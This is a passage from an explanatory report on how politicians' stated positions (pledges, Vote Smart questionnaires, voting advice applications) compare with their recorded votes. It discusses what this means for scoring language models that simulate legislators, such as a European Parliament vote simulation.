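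Coalition partners seem to keep to their agreements fairly well. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation, examined 188 promises in the agreement that Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats signed in 2013. The government fulfilled almost 80 per cent of them at least partly. Both sides had already accepted these promises, so the figure doesn't show how much of its manifesto either side had dropped to reach the agreement.

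### A matching vote, a kept pledge and a new policy

Government parties keep more of their pledges than opposition parties do, yet in the Dutch data they vote against their stated positions far more often. Both findings can be true because carrying out a promise takes power, whereas voting for it takes only the freedom to do so. Suppose an invented party promises to raise the minimum wage, or, in the last row, to leave it alone:

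| What happens | Does the vote match? | Is the pledge kept? | Does policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In opposition, the party votes for a rise and loses | Yes | No | No |
| In government, it rejects an opposition motion for a rise, and the cabinet later orders the same rise by decree | No | Yes | Yes |
| In opposition, it votes against a budget that includes the rise because it dislikes the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
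| It promised to leave the wage alone, and nobody proposes a change | No vote | Yes | No |

These cases do occur. Governments at least partly fulfilled 45 per cent of the pledges made by German opposition parties, either because a governing party wanted the same thing or because the policy was uncontroversial. Of the governing parties' 8,547 pledges, 755 were promises to leave something unchanged, and the parties kept 89 per cent of those. Economic growth also raised the chance that a government would keep its promises, although growth is not evidence of what a party believes.

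The two kinds of research also start from different lists of issues. A party can leave subjects that divide its members out of its manifesto, but a voting advice application includes questions on them anyway. Fivaz and colleagues count this as an advantage, because their results don't depend on which promises a party chose to make. The drawback for a tester is that some of the answers concern matters the party had thought little about.

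### Evidence from other countries

Few researchers have repeated the comparison of parties' answers and votes in other countries. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) report in their overview *Voting Advice Applications* that these applications have appeared in more than 80 countries. They review research on turnout, vote choice and the reliability of the advice, but mention no study that checks the answers against votes in parliament.

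According to Fivaz and colleagues, Skop (2010) found that Czech parties and politicians kept to their positions significantly less often than the Dutch and the Swiss, and suggested that the country's short experience of democracy might be the reason. Their chapter gives no Czech percentage. Czech coalition politics could be another explanation. *Election Pledges in the Czech Republic (2010–2013)* (2015) concludes that Czech parties do try to fulfil their pledges, and attributes their modest success to the structure of the party system.

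The European Data Portal's *election calculator* page describes a Czech tool for voters with two parts. One compares a user's answers with real votes from the previous parliament, and the other compares them with answers from parties or candidates. A voter who favoured nuclear energy could get a different recommendation from each part if a party like the CDA had just spent four years in government.

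*Party positions in voting advice applications and election manifestos* (Flack, 2020), a University of Twente thesis, compared six German parties' answers to the 2017 Wahl-O-Mat with their manifestos for the same election. Flack found that all six had departed from their own manifestos at least once. A tester can therefore get two different answer keys for the same party from its stated positions alone.

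## US congressional candidates' questionnaire answers and their roll-call votes

The United States, like Switzerland, has a questionnaire for individual candidates, and Congress records many votes by name. Members of Congress don't sign coalition agreements, but almost all belong to one of two parties whose voting records have moved far apart. Party alone therefore predicts most of a member's votes, which makes it hard to test whether a questionnaire or a language model captures anything about the member beyond party.

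### The Vote Smart questionnaire

Vote Smart, a non-profit organisation, has sent congressional candidates a policy questionnaire before every election since 1992. It called the questionnaire the National Political Awareness Test (NPAT) until 2008 and then renamed it the Political Courage Test. The new name refers to candidates' willingness to answer. They pass if they return the form, whatever they write on it, and fail if they refuse.

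Vote Smart's *Political Courage Test* (2024) covers fifteen topics, mostly with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the candidate supports a wealth tax, the forgiveness of federal student loans, or a requirement to show government identification at the polls. Some questions, such as whether a candidate "generally" supports gun control, are too broad to be answered by a vote on any one bill. Older editions often asked candidates to tick the principles they supported from a list. On taxes and spending, these editions offered six options, from "greatly increase" to "eliminate entirely".

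Most congressional candidates no longer answer Vote Smart's questionnaire. The response rate fell from 72 per cent in 1996 to 38 per cent in 2010 and 23 per cent in 2012, according to Vote Smart's *Candidates Flunk 20-Year Study of Political Courage* (2012). In 2014, 20 per cent of 1,282 candidates answered. Vote Smart's *76% of Congressional Candidates Flunk Courage Test* (2020) reports a rate of 24 per cent in 2020, although staff contacted candidates up to 14 times. The most common reason candidates gave for refusing was fear that opponents would use their answers in attack advertisements.

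Vote Smart's low response rate isn't unusual. Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American politics, received replies to its own candidate survey from 19.2 per cent of the 28,246 candidates it covered in 2024, its highest rate since the survey began in 2018.

A tester using Vote Smart's data also has to check whether the candidate or Vote Smart's staff supplied each answer. When a candidate refuses to answer, staff infer her likely positions from her public record, which includes her voting record, according to Vote Smart's *About the Political Courage Test*. Comparing these inferred positions with her votes as if she had stated them would guarantee some matches, because staff may have used the same votes to infer the positions. Candidates can also change their answers at any time, so a comparison with later votes needs a copy of the answers from before the election.

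### Who answers, and who goes on to vote

Researchers can compare answers with votes only for candidates who both answered the questionnaire and won, and few did both. Between 1992 and 2012, 52 per cent of challengers answered Vote Smart's questions, but only 26 per cent of sitting members did, although sitting members are the most likely to win. Of the respondents whose results Ballotpedia tracked in 2024, only about a fifth won their elections.

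Some candidates refuse to answer the questionnaire, which creates a selection problem. Those who answer might be more consistent than those who refuse, because a candidate who expects to vote as she promised has less to fear from putting her promises in writing. But they could also be less consistent, if the candidates who refuse are experienced members who know what they will have to vote on.

The uncertainty that non-respondents add depends heavily on the response rate. If 72 of 100 newly elected members answered, and their votes matched their answers 73 per cent of the time, the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 53 to 81 per cent, because the other 28 members' votes might never or always have matched the answers they would have given. If only 20 had answered, with the same match rate, the range would be 15 to 95 per cent.

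*Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) gives some reason to think the truth is less alarming than those extremes. Between 1996 and 2008, the House Democrats and Republicans who had answered the questionnaire at least twice moved apart in their voting by almost exactly as much as the parties did in the whole House. Earlier research cited there found that respondents' districts were broadly typical in partisanship and competitiveness, though respondents spent less on their campaigns. But these comparisons can't show whether candidates who refused to answer would have voted consistently with their answers if they had given them. The data also end before the response rate reached its lowest levels, so low response would probably do more harm to an answer key built today.

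### Environmental promises and votes

Ringquist and Dasse (2004), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises*, matched answers to the 1996 questionnaire with roll-call votes on the environment in the following Congress. Members voted as they had answered 73 per cent of the time. The answers helped predict votes even after the researchers allowed for party, race, gender, campaign contributions and the member's earlier environmental votes. To correct for selection, the researchers used a standard statistical model with two linked equations, one for whether a case enters the data and one for the outcome. The accuracy of the correction depends on the model's assumptions about the missing cases.

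The mismatch rate of 27 per cent is about twice that of Swiss MPs, but it covers only environmental policy, which may not be typical. A wider project led by Ringquist paired answers and campaign statements with votes on directly related bills, according to its summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. The Indiana Daily Student's *Professor studies political promises* (2004) reported that, in early results, votes supported about 62 per cent of the claims made by members of Congress. The two parties kept their word about equally often overall, but Republicans were less likely to follow through on the environment and Democrats on gun control.

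Ringquist and Dasse concluded that members of Congress routinely keep their promises. Nine years later, Ringquist, Neshkova and Aamidor concluded in *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* (2013) that members routinely break them. A rate of 73 per cent could support either conclusion, since it means that members keep most of their promises but break more than one in four.

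In the later paper, members were much more likely to break a pro-environmental promise than an anti-environmental one. Ringquist and his co-authors link broken promises to partisanship, the influence of constituents and the majority party, and the likely consequences for policy. Another plausible reason is that a pro-environmental answer pleases many voters and has no downside during a campaign, whereas a pro-environmental vote may impose costs on an industry in the member's district.

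Mismatches between answers and votes are worse for a tester when they lean one way than when they are random. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators give a green answer, but 22 of those 60 vote against it, and 5 of the other 40 vote green. Answers and votes then agree in 73 cases, and 43 legislators cast green votes. A model that predicted every vote perfectly would score 73 per cent against the questionnaire. It would also appear to have an anti-environmental bias, because it would predict 43 green votes, compared with 60 green answers.

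### Placing politicians on a scale

Matching single questions to single votes uses only a small part of either record. Political scientists therefore often reduce a whole set of votes or answers to an ideal point, a number that places a politician on a scale, usually from liberal to conservative. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates’ Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, set out the standard model. Each vote is a choice between the status quo, at position *a* on the scale, and the policy the bill would bring about, at position *b*. A member with ideal point *x* prefers whichever is closer to her, and a random term *ε* stands for everything else that might affect her vote:

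P(yes) = P[(*x* − *a*)² − (*x* − *b*)² + *ε* > 0]

(The paper prints the two squared distances in the opposite order, which would make members prefer the more distant policy.) Multiplying out the squares gives

(*x* − *a*)² − (*x* − *b*)² = 2(*b* − *a*)(*x* − *m*), where *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2

The midpoint *m* between the bill and the status quo divides likely supporters from likely opponents. With a status quo at 0.4 and a bill at −0.4, the midpoint is 0, and legislators to the left of 0 tend to vote yes. The researcher observes only the votes and searches for the positions that make them most probable. The same method works on questionnaire answers.

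Two members on the same side of a vote's midpoint tend to vote the same way, so researchers can learn nothing about their order from that vote except through the random term. For example, two Democrats at −0.7 and −0.3 both favour the bill at −0.4. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a vote that divides Democrats, such as one on a bill at −0.8 against a status quo at −0.2. The midpoint is then −0.5, so the first tends to vote yes and the second no. When most votes split along party lines, few of them distinguish between members of the same party.

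### Six measures of the same politicians

Tausanovitch and Warshaw compared six measures of congressional candidates' ideology. These are based on candidates' answers to the Vote Smart questionnaire, their votes in state legislatures, their donors, their Twitter followers, ratings by ordinary survey respondents, and ratings by "experts". The experts are state legislators and party convention delegates, who place candidates on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

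Each of the six measures typically puts candidates in the correct party more than 95 per cent of the time. The measures agree much less within a party, where the average correlation between two of them is 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other explains, which is 33 per cent for Democrats and 18 per cent for Republicans.

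The correlations between the questionnaire and the other five measures vary widely:

| Questionnaire compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in state legislatures | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Expert ratings | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Survey respondents' ratings | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Campaign donors | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Twitter followers | 0.85 | 0.20 |

State legislatures show a high correlation between stated positions and votes, but the two measures aren't independent. Researchers use the questionnaire to put legislators from different states on a common scale, which probably raises the correlation.

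Tausanovitch and Warshaw see two possible explanations for the low correlations within parties. Donors, followers and experts may be responding to different aspects of a politician, so that the six numbers don't all reflect a single ideology. Or all six may measure the same ideology badly. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If half the variation in each of two measures were random noise, they would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured the same thing.

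### How much the measures add to party

Tausanovitch and Warshaw next tested whether the measures predict votes in the House from 2001 to 2012. Their baseline is a rule that knows only each member's party. They define the gain from a measure as the share of the baseline's errors that it removes:

improvement over party = (errors of the party rule − errors using the measure) / errors of the party rule

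In the test most relevant to voters, they took measures from before a new member had held a House seat and predicted her votes in her first term:

| Measure taken before the first term | Members | Party rule correct | Measure correct | Improvement over party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in a state legislature | 110 | 93.6% | 94.2% | 9.4% |
| Questionnaire answers | 39 | 93.4% | 93.9% | 7.3% |
| Expert ratings | 44 | 92.1% | 92.5% | 5.2% |
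| Campaign donors | 330 | 92.4% | 92.7% | 3.5% |
| Survey respondents' ratings | 188 | 92.6% | 92.8% | 2.0% |

In every 1,000 votes by members who had answered the questionnaire, the party rule would make 66 mistakes, and using their answers would reduce that to 61. Nearly all of the resulting 93.9 per cent accuracy comes from knowing the member's party, so that figure alone could make the questionnaire seem a much better guide to votes than it is.

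Yet no single score could have done much better. For sitting members, Tausanovitch and Warshaw also tried scores calculated from the same votes the scores were used to predict. The most widely used, DW-NOMINATE, removed only 15 per cent of the party rule's errors, and a method designed to classify as many votes as possible correctly on one scale removed 19 per cent. The questionnaire's 7.3 per cent is respectable by comparison, though it rests on only 39 members.

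The researchers also checked how well each measure reproduces differences in DW-NOMINATE scores among members of the same party. None of the measures taken before members entered the House explained more than about a third of the variation in their later scores, and most explained much less. They had too few new senators to test the questionnaire or the expert ratings in the Senate.

### Strong agreement overall, weak agreement within a party

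A measure can agree closely with voting records across the whole House and still fail to tell two Democrats apart, because the distance between the parties is so large. Let *g* be the gap between the two parties' averages, counted in standard deviations of the members within a party, and let *r* be the correlation within each party. If the parties are equal in size and *g* is the same on both measures, the correlation across all members is

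overall correlation = (*g*²/4 + *r*) / (*g*²/4 + 1)

With a gap of six standard deviations between the parties, the overall correlation becomes (9 + *r*)/10, where *r* is the correlation within each party. Two measures that are uncorrelated within each party (*r* = 0) still correlate at 0.9 overall, and raising *r* to 0.5 increases the overall correlation only to 0.95. A high overall correlation is therefore almost no evidence that a measure can rank members of the same party.

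The same arithmetic applies to a language model that imitates a named politician. Her party alone is enough to predict more than nine in ten of her votes and to place her close to her true position on a left–right scale that covers both parties. Party alone also predicts most of the votes of Swiss MPs.

A tester can use the improvement formula to separate knowledge of the politician from knowledge of her party. If the party rule gets 924 of 1,000 votes right and the model gets 930, the model makes 70 errors instead of 76, an improvement of about 8 per cent. A more direct test would use only votes on which the party split, or ask the model which of two party colleagues is more conservative.

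Even this last test needs a reference, and different references give different results. In 2010, Dave Reichert, a Republican congressman, was among the most liberal members of his party judging by his roll-call votes, but in its conservative wing judging by his donors. Peter King, another Republican, also voted like one of the party's most liberal members, but survey responses and his Twitter followers placed him in its more conservative half. Among Democrats, Chris Van Hollen voted near the middle of his party, but experts rated him one of its most liberal members. A model that describes King as a fairly conservative Republican matches his reputation but not his votes. This mistake may be common, because models learn about politicians largely from what people write about them.

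### The case for trusting the questionnaire

Some researchers prefer the questionnaire to roll-call votes as evidence of what politicians want, because a vote also depends on party leaders and on which proposals reach the floor. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001) used the answers to place House candidates on a scale that includes the losers, who have no votes in Congress to compare. They found, according to Moskowitz and colleagues, that losing candidates' positions did not follow the preferences of their districts.

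Moskowitz and colleagues use the questionnaire mainly because it repeats the same questions each year, while the questions Congress votes on change. If leaders schedule more votes on subjects that divide the parties, members' voting scores will move apart even if no member's views have changed. About 15 per cent of House roll calls between 1997 and 2010 concerned social policy, compared with around 9 per cent in most other Congresses since the late 1970s. Moskowitz and colleagues found their strongest evidence of growing polarisation on cultural questions such as abortion and drugs, where the gap between the parties' average answers was about two-thirds larger among members entering Congress than among those leaving.

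To keep the questions constant, Moskowitz and colleagues estimated ideal points using only the questions that appeared in every edition from 1996 to 2008. Across 611 pairs of questionnaires that the same candidate had completed two years apart, the average change was 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. By contrast, the average voting score of the 44 Republicans who served throughout the period rose from 0.54 to 0.64, while that of long-serving Democrats barely changed. The researchers conclude that members' views remained stable, and that the parties grew further apart because more conservative Republicans replaced moderate ones.

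The evidence for stability is weaker than the tiny average change suggests, because it mostly covers short intervals. A rise of 0.098 over twelve years is about 0.016 every two years. Republicans' questionnaire scores rose by 0.008 between consecutive elections. The reported *t*-statistic implies a margin of error of about ±0.018, so a true rise of 0.016 is well within range. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but they seem similar because, among Republicans who had answered the questionnaire, newcomers were about 0.10 more conservative than leavers on both.

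Moskowitz and colleagues also argue that the answers reflect genuine beliefs, because candidates changed them sensibly in response to events. After the attacks of September 2001, 69 of 139 candidates switched to supporting more money for defence intelligence, and only three switched the other way. But a candidate who cared only about winning would have made the same switch, since voters had changed their minds too. The researchers accept that the answers may reflect both personal views and pressure from constituents, and claim only to measure the positions candidates express.

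Coding the answers also takes some interpretation. On the lists of principles, Moskowitz and colleagues record an unticked box as opposition. A candidate who skipped a principle because she was undecided or in a hurry would therefore count as opposing it, and a model that called her undecided would be marked wrong.

Such choices may help explain why researchers can reach different conclusions from the same questionnaire. In Tausanovitch and Warshaw's analysis of answers from 1996 to 2006, nearly all the movement away from the centre occurred among Democrats, whereas in Moskowitz and colleagues' fixed set of questions it occurred almost entirely among Republicans, which agrees with the voting record. The two papers use different selections of questions and candidates, so naming "the Vote Smart questionnaire" does not fully specify a test's answer key.

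Campaign statements can also be compared with the bills that members later introduce or co-sponsor. The political scientist Tracy Sulkin looked at these bills because they show initiative, while votes come at the end of the process and only a small share of bills reach one. The Illinois News Bureau reports that on 14 of 18 issues, members who had talked about the issue in their campaigns were significantly more active on it afterwards. This is evidence that members tend to work on the issues they campaigned on, but it doesn't show which side they take.

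### Combining the measures

If every measure mixes a politician's general position with peculiarities of its own, it might help to keep only what the measures share. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, propose a way to do this. For each source *s*, such as votes, donations or campaign platforms, they calculate the distance *D* between every pair of candidates *i* and *j*. They then search for one set of consensus positions *z* whose distances come as close as possible to those in all the sources at once. On a single scale, the method minimises

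the sum over all sources and pairs of (*D*ᵢⱼ⁽ˢ⁾ − *w*ₛ|*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ|)²

The weight *w*ₛ lets each source have its own units. Because only distances matter, one source can run from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, and sources can differ on whether liberals are on the left or the right. When a source has no score for a candidate, the method leaves out that source's pairs that include her and places her using the other sources. Meisels and her co-authors then split each original measure into the part that the consensus position accounts for and a remainder specific to that source.

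The choice of measure can change the answer to a research question. Tests of the same relationship with different existing measures sometimes gave results that differed in direction as well as size. A consensus score gives researchers a single result that doesn't depend on the quirks of one source.

The consensus score doesn't recover a candidate's sincere preferences, though. Meisels and colleagues take no position on whether the part common to the sources is ideology, strategy or strength of partisanship. A bias shared by several sources would survive in the consensus. The sources also agree most about party, so a high overall correlation with the consensus score could come mostly from party.

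A consensus score would be a better reference than donations or expert ratings alone for testing a model on a question such as "Is King more conservative than Reichert?" It can't be the answer key for a question about a particular policy, because two members can have the same score and opposite views on a wealth tax. To mark an answer about either member, a tester still has to choose between what the member told Vote Smart and how the member voted.

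## Simulated members of the European Parliament scored against recorded votes

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier scored their simulation of the European Parliament against recorded votes. Party determines votes less there than in the US Congress. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups that combine parties from many countries, and majorities change from one policy to the next. When a member's group and her national party disagree, she has to choose between them. The group can advance her career inside the parliament, but the national party decides whether she will be a candidate at the next election.

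Kreutner and colleagues selected 47 important votes from 2024, on proposals such as the AI Act, the Nature Restoration Law and a fund for Ukraine. They counted a vote as important if the proposal had its own press release and debate. The 710 members who took part made 27,770 individual choices.

### What the model reads and answers

The short persona lists the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. A second version replaces this list with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article.

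The model also needs information about the proposal. A title such as "Driving licences" is too vague, the legal texts were too long for the models, and official press releases emphasize a proposal's benefits. The researchers therefore used the speeches that each group's representative gives before the vote to explain the group's position. They shuffled the speeches, hid the speakers' identities and replaced the names of politicians, parties and groups with placeholders.

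The model then votes, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Its input is therefore stated arguments, and its answers are scored against recorded votes. Since one of the speeches usually comes from the member's own group, the model can do well by recognising which speech sounds Green, for example, without prior information about the Greens' position on a methane regulation.

### How the scoring works

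About 77 per cent of the real votes were "for", 17 per cent "against" and 6 per cent abstentions. A program that always predicted "for" would be right that often, so Kreutner and colleagues used a stricter measure, the weighted F1 score.

The calculation starts with two figures for each of the three answers. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's "against" predictions (for example) that were correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the real "against" votes that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

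F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The weighted score is the average of the three F1 scores, with each answer weighted by its share of the real votes. For the program that always prints "for", precision is 0.77 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87. Its F1 for the other two answers is 0, so its weighted score is 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. (The exact figure is 0.666.)

The best simulation, which used Meta's Llama3-70B with the short persona and written reasoning, scored 0.793. That is 38 per cent of the way from the baseline of 0.666 to a perfect score of 1. The score is not the percentage of votes predicted correctly, and it can't be compared with the 77 per cent above.

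The models almost entirely failed to predict abstentions. Llama3-70B almost never predicted one. Alibaba's Qwen-72B predicted more, but only 13 per cent of those predictions were correct, and it found fewer than 10 per cent of the actual abstentions. These errors barely affect the overall score because abstentions carry little weight in it. A model that got every other vote right and marked every abstention as "for" would still score 0.91.

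Kreutner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Only about 1 per cent of the speeches were neutral, so the prompt rarely contained an argument for abstaining. Most real abstentions came from groups that usually oppose the majority and risk little by abstaining, whereas groups trying to hold a majority together need every vote. A simulated member also faces no consequences for defying her group or national party, so has less reason to avoid taking a side by abstaining.

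### Scores for the political groups

The simulation scored worst for the groups at the two ends of the political spectrum. In this table, the second column gives the score for always answering "for", and the third gives the score for a rule based on speeches, which the next part of this section explains:

| Group | Always "for" | Speech rule | Llama3-70B simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.711 |
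| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| Greens | 0.768 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.592 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.529 |

Kreutner and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty representing people whose views are far from the models' own. Without a persona, Llama3-70B voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, which put it closest to the Socialists and Renew.

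The high scores are less impressive when compared with the baselines. For Renew, the simulation did no better than always answering "for". A baseline of 0.901 implies that about 93 per cent of Renew's votes were "for", so a model that tends to answer "for" will seem to represent the group faithfully even if it has no information about it. The largest gains over the baseline were for the two groups on the right. The simulation must have used some information about these groups, although it made many mistakes.

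For these groups and the Left, the model often mispredicted the group line, meaning the position most of a group's members took. It predicted that the Left would support measures on Ukraine and on digital services that collect citizens' data, when the group had opposed them or abstained. It also overestimated the Conservatives' support for protecting nature and cutting emissions. Across all seven groups, it predicted 86.3 per cent of group lines correctly, or 90.2 per cent excluding lines to abstain, none of which it predicted.

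### Copying the group

Kreutner and colleagues also tested two stronger baselines. Both classify the speech by a group's representative as favourable or not, then assign that position to every member of the group. One used BERT, an older language model they trained on 15,389 speeches from earlier years, and scored 0.762. The other used Llama3-70B and scored 0.755. The simulation scored higher than both, although the baselines had the advantage of using information about which group each speech came from. For the European People's Party, however, the BERT baseline did better than the simulation.

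The paper doesn't report a score for predicting that each member follows their group's actual line. Broniecki and Høyland, in *If all votes were recorded*, put MEPs' loyalty to their groups at roughly 90 per cent of votes between 2019 and 2023. If members were as loyal in 2024, this method would probably score around 0.9, well above the simulation.

Applying this rule requires knowing the group's line, which the model had to infer. But the rule's score would show how much of the simulation's score could come from knowing the group alone. As in Congress, only the votes on which a member broke with her group can show that a model represents her individually. Kreutner and colleagues found that most of the errors for Renew, the Socialists and the Greens involved members who had broken with their group.

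The simulated members disagreed with their own groups nearly as much as real members do, but the model may not have identified the right rebels. If 10 of 100 Greens rebel and the model predicts that 10 different Greens will, it matches the amount of dissent but gets 20 votes wrong. Predicting that every member votes with the group would get only 10 wrong.

A further experiment with the smaller Llama3-8B suggests that the model had little information about most individual members. Given only a name, it scored 0.681, barely above the baseline. Adding the European group raised the score to 0.718, and adding the national party instead raised it to 0.722. The full persona reached only 0.728. When the model was given only the name, its output included the correct group at least once for just 150 of 653 members.

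### Reversing the speeches

To see how much the arguments mattered, the researchers had Llama3-70B rewrite each speech to take the opposite side, using only information from the original. Three volunteers checked one rewritten speech for each proposal and judged that 43 of the 47 expressed the opposite position.

The model scored 0.753 with the reversed speeches, down from 0.772 with the real ones. It gave both sets of answers without written reasoning. The drop of 0.019 is small for a complete reversal of the arguments.

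Simulated Socialists, Greens and liberals mostly kept their votes, while simulated members of the Left and the two right-wing groups switched to "against" more often. Kreutner and colleagues take this as further evidence that models keep to unfamiliar viewpoints less consistently. Their explanation is plausible, but recorded votes can't be used to check this part of the experiment, because real members heard the real speeches and nobody knows which of them would have changed their votes after hearing the opposite case. The small drop shows that the model relied more on the persona than on the side each speech took, which could be a strength or a weakness in a simulated politician.

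### Other simulations and newer models

The Llama and Qwen models in this study date from 2024 and are much less capable than those of late 2026. The researchers chose Llama because its training data ended before the first vote, on 16 January 2024. Qwen's developer hasn't disclosed its cut-off date. The researchers had good reason to avoid newer models, because a model trained after the votes might have had the results in its training data. Running a current model on the same 47 votes would therefore prove little, and a fair repeat would need votes held after that model's training.

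Kreutner and colleagues cite earlier work in which conventional machine learning barely beat the majority baseline for the European Parliament, and work on Congress in which agents built on language models outperformed older methods. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also simulates MEPs' votes. The model receives a debate topic and a speech and must vote "for" or "against", with no option to abstain. Proprietary models did better than open-weight models. Most models did worst when the prompt said that every member was female, although the recorded votes used for scoring stayed the same.

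*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tests newer models, but against official justifications for laws instead of votes. Six models wrote justifications for 15 Romanian legislative changes, and a language model graded how close each came to the real document. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged more than 4.6 out of 5, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4. All six did well on routine laws, such as those that put EU directives into effect, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. These results make it likely that current models would beat 0.793 on a new set of European votes, but can't show by how much, because a justification is a stated position and not a vote.

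### What a recorded vote leaves out

One of the simulated members belonged to Sinn Féin, an Irish party in the Left group. The model had her vote for the Nature Restoration Law and explain that the planet's ecosystems were close to collapse. The real member voted against it. The tester can mark the prediction wrong, but the roll call doesn't show whether she disliked the aim, thought the law too weak, worried about farmers or followed an instruction.

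A member's vote can differ from her own view because of party discipline or tactics, as the Swiss and Dutch votes suggest, or because a law bundles many provisions together. A model may therefore correctly describe a member as supporting a law's main aim but still predict her vote incorrectly.

Recorded votes also depend on who controls the agenda. In the European Union, the Commission drafts the laws, and by the final vote negotiators have usually removed what a majority would not accept.

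Absences leave a larger gap in the data than abstentions do. With 705 seats, 47 votes could have produced 33,135 choices, and about 16 per cent of these are missing. Kreutner and colleagues excluded these cases, which assumes that the missing votes would have resembled the others. Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl argue in *No News Is News* that researchers often can't assume this. If members caught between their group and their national party stay away on purpose, the test loses some of its hardest cases.

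### Which votes the parliament records by name

Many parliaments record only some votes by name, in what are called roll calls. *Roll-Call Vote Selection* (Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues, 2020) examined the rules of 145 legislative chambers. Roll calls were not the standard way to vote in 72 per cent of them, and only 12 per cent used roll calls for every vote. *Selection Effects in Roll Call Votes* (Hug, 2006) surveyed 92 countries and found that only 20 published all their parliamentary votes.

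The European Parliament requires a roll call on final votes. For most other votes, including those on amendments, a political group or one-twentieth of the members has to request one. Researchers disagree about why groups do so. In *Legislative Voting Behavior, Seen and Unseen*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hug (2008) built a model in which leaders request roll calls to discipline their members. Stefan Thierse found that groups more often want to advertise their positions. If discipline is the motive, recorded votes will make members look more loyal to their groups than they usually are.

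*Off the Record* (Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues, 2006) was the first study to compare the European Parliament's roll-call votes with all its votes, using data from 1999 and 2000. Resolutions that don't make law accounted for more than three-quarters of roll calls but less than half of all votes. Four committees produced over two-thirds of roll calls but less than a third of all votes. The Greens requested far more roll calls than was proportionate to their size.

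An unrepresentative set of votes doesn't necessarily distort every result. *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?* (Hix, Noury and Roland, 2018) examines a 2009 rule change that made roll calls compulsory on final legislative votes. If political groups had been requesting roll calls mainly when their members were united or under pressure, unity on final votes should have fallen relative to other votes after the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, average unity rose by 0.010 on final votes and by 0.028 on amendments, and the difference between these increases was too small to distinguish from zero. Hix and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't show how members behave when their individual votes aren't recorded, because the comparison includes only roll calls.

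The pandemic provided a better test, because MEPs voted remotely from May 2020 to March 2022 and the parliament recorded almost every vote so that members could check that it had counted theirs correctly. It took 97.6 per cent of votes by roll call in this period, compared with 44.5 per cent in the rest of the term up to the end of 2023. Broniecki and Høyland compared how final votes and other votes changed between the two periods. The rules for final votes stayed the same, so any change in those should reflect the pandemic and not the recording. They estimate that if the parliament recorded every vote, the average margin would be 29 votes wider and loyalty to the group about 2 percentage points lower.

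The loyalty estimate depends heavily on that comparison. During remote voting, loyalty on amendments and other non-final votes was about one point higher, the opposite of what the discipline theory predicts. Loyalty on final votes was about three points higher, and the two-point effect is the difference between these increases. If the pandemic affected final votes and amendments differently, the estimate is wrong.

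*When all votes were recorded*, an earlier paper by Broniecki and Høyland (2023), compared the two periods more simply and found that the change varied by group. Greens, Socialists and members of the Left were less loyal during remote voting, while the European People's Party was more loyal. The groups also appeared closer together on European integration. These differences could affect a comparison of how faithfully a model represents each group, even if they cancel out in the overall score.

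Swiss data allow a more direct comparison, because Hug obtained the votes that the country's lower house recorded but did not publish between 1995 and 2003. Hix and colleagues report that Hug found parties were more united on average when votes were public.

A bias of about two points in loyalty would hardly change the assessment of Kreutner and colleagues' simulation. Their selection of 47 proposals probably matters more. In Broniecki and Høyland's data, the margin on final votes was on average 110 votes wider than on other roll calls, because members had already fought over the details. On amendments, "for" would probably be less dominant, and a model that tends to predict "for" would make more mistakes. The selection also left out the 2024 laws on migration and asylum, which shared a single debate, so the test of how well models represent the far right includes no votes on those laws.

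### The case for using roll calls anyway

A recorded vote is public, so anyone can check it without relying on a politician's description of herself or a researcher's interpretation of her. A member who votes against her group may lose influence, and one who votes against her voters may lose her seat, whereas answering a questionnaire commits her to much less. Votes also decide whether a proposal becomes law.

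Some scholars also think that the selection problem rarely matters in practice. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who pioneered the analysis of roll calls in Congress, called the argument "logically correct but empirically irrelevant" there because the recorded votes are so varied. Ainsley and colleagues, who quote them, disagree. In their simulations, estimates of members' positions were inaccurate even when members requested roll calls only to display their views. Accuracy depended on the share of votes that the chamber recorded, so estimates could be wrong even with a large number of recorded votes if these were a small share of the total.

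When a chatbot has to predict how an MEP will vote, party discipline is part of what it must predict, so the effect of discipline on recorded votes does not make them a flawed reference. The selection of which votes are recorded becomes a problem when a tester generalises from them to the rest of the MEP's work in parliament.

### Swiss lawmaker agents and their speeches

In the October 2026 thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes and speeches between 2003 and 2023. For each lawmaker, a model turned these records into a network linking documents, policies, votes and the people each policy affects. The agent searches this network when taking a position. It also receives the lawmaker's vote on the proposal being considered, so votes can't independently test its answer.

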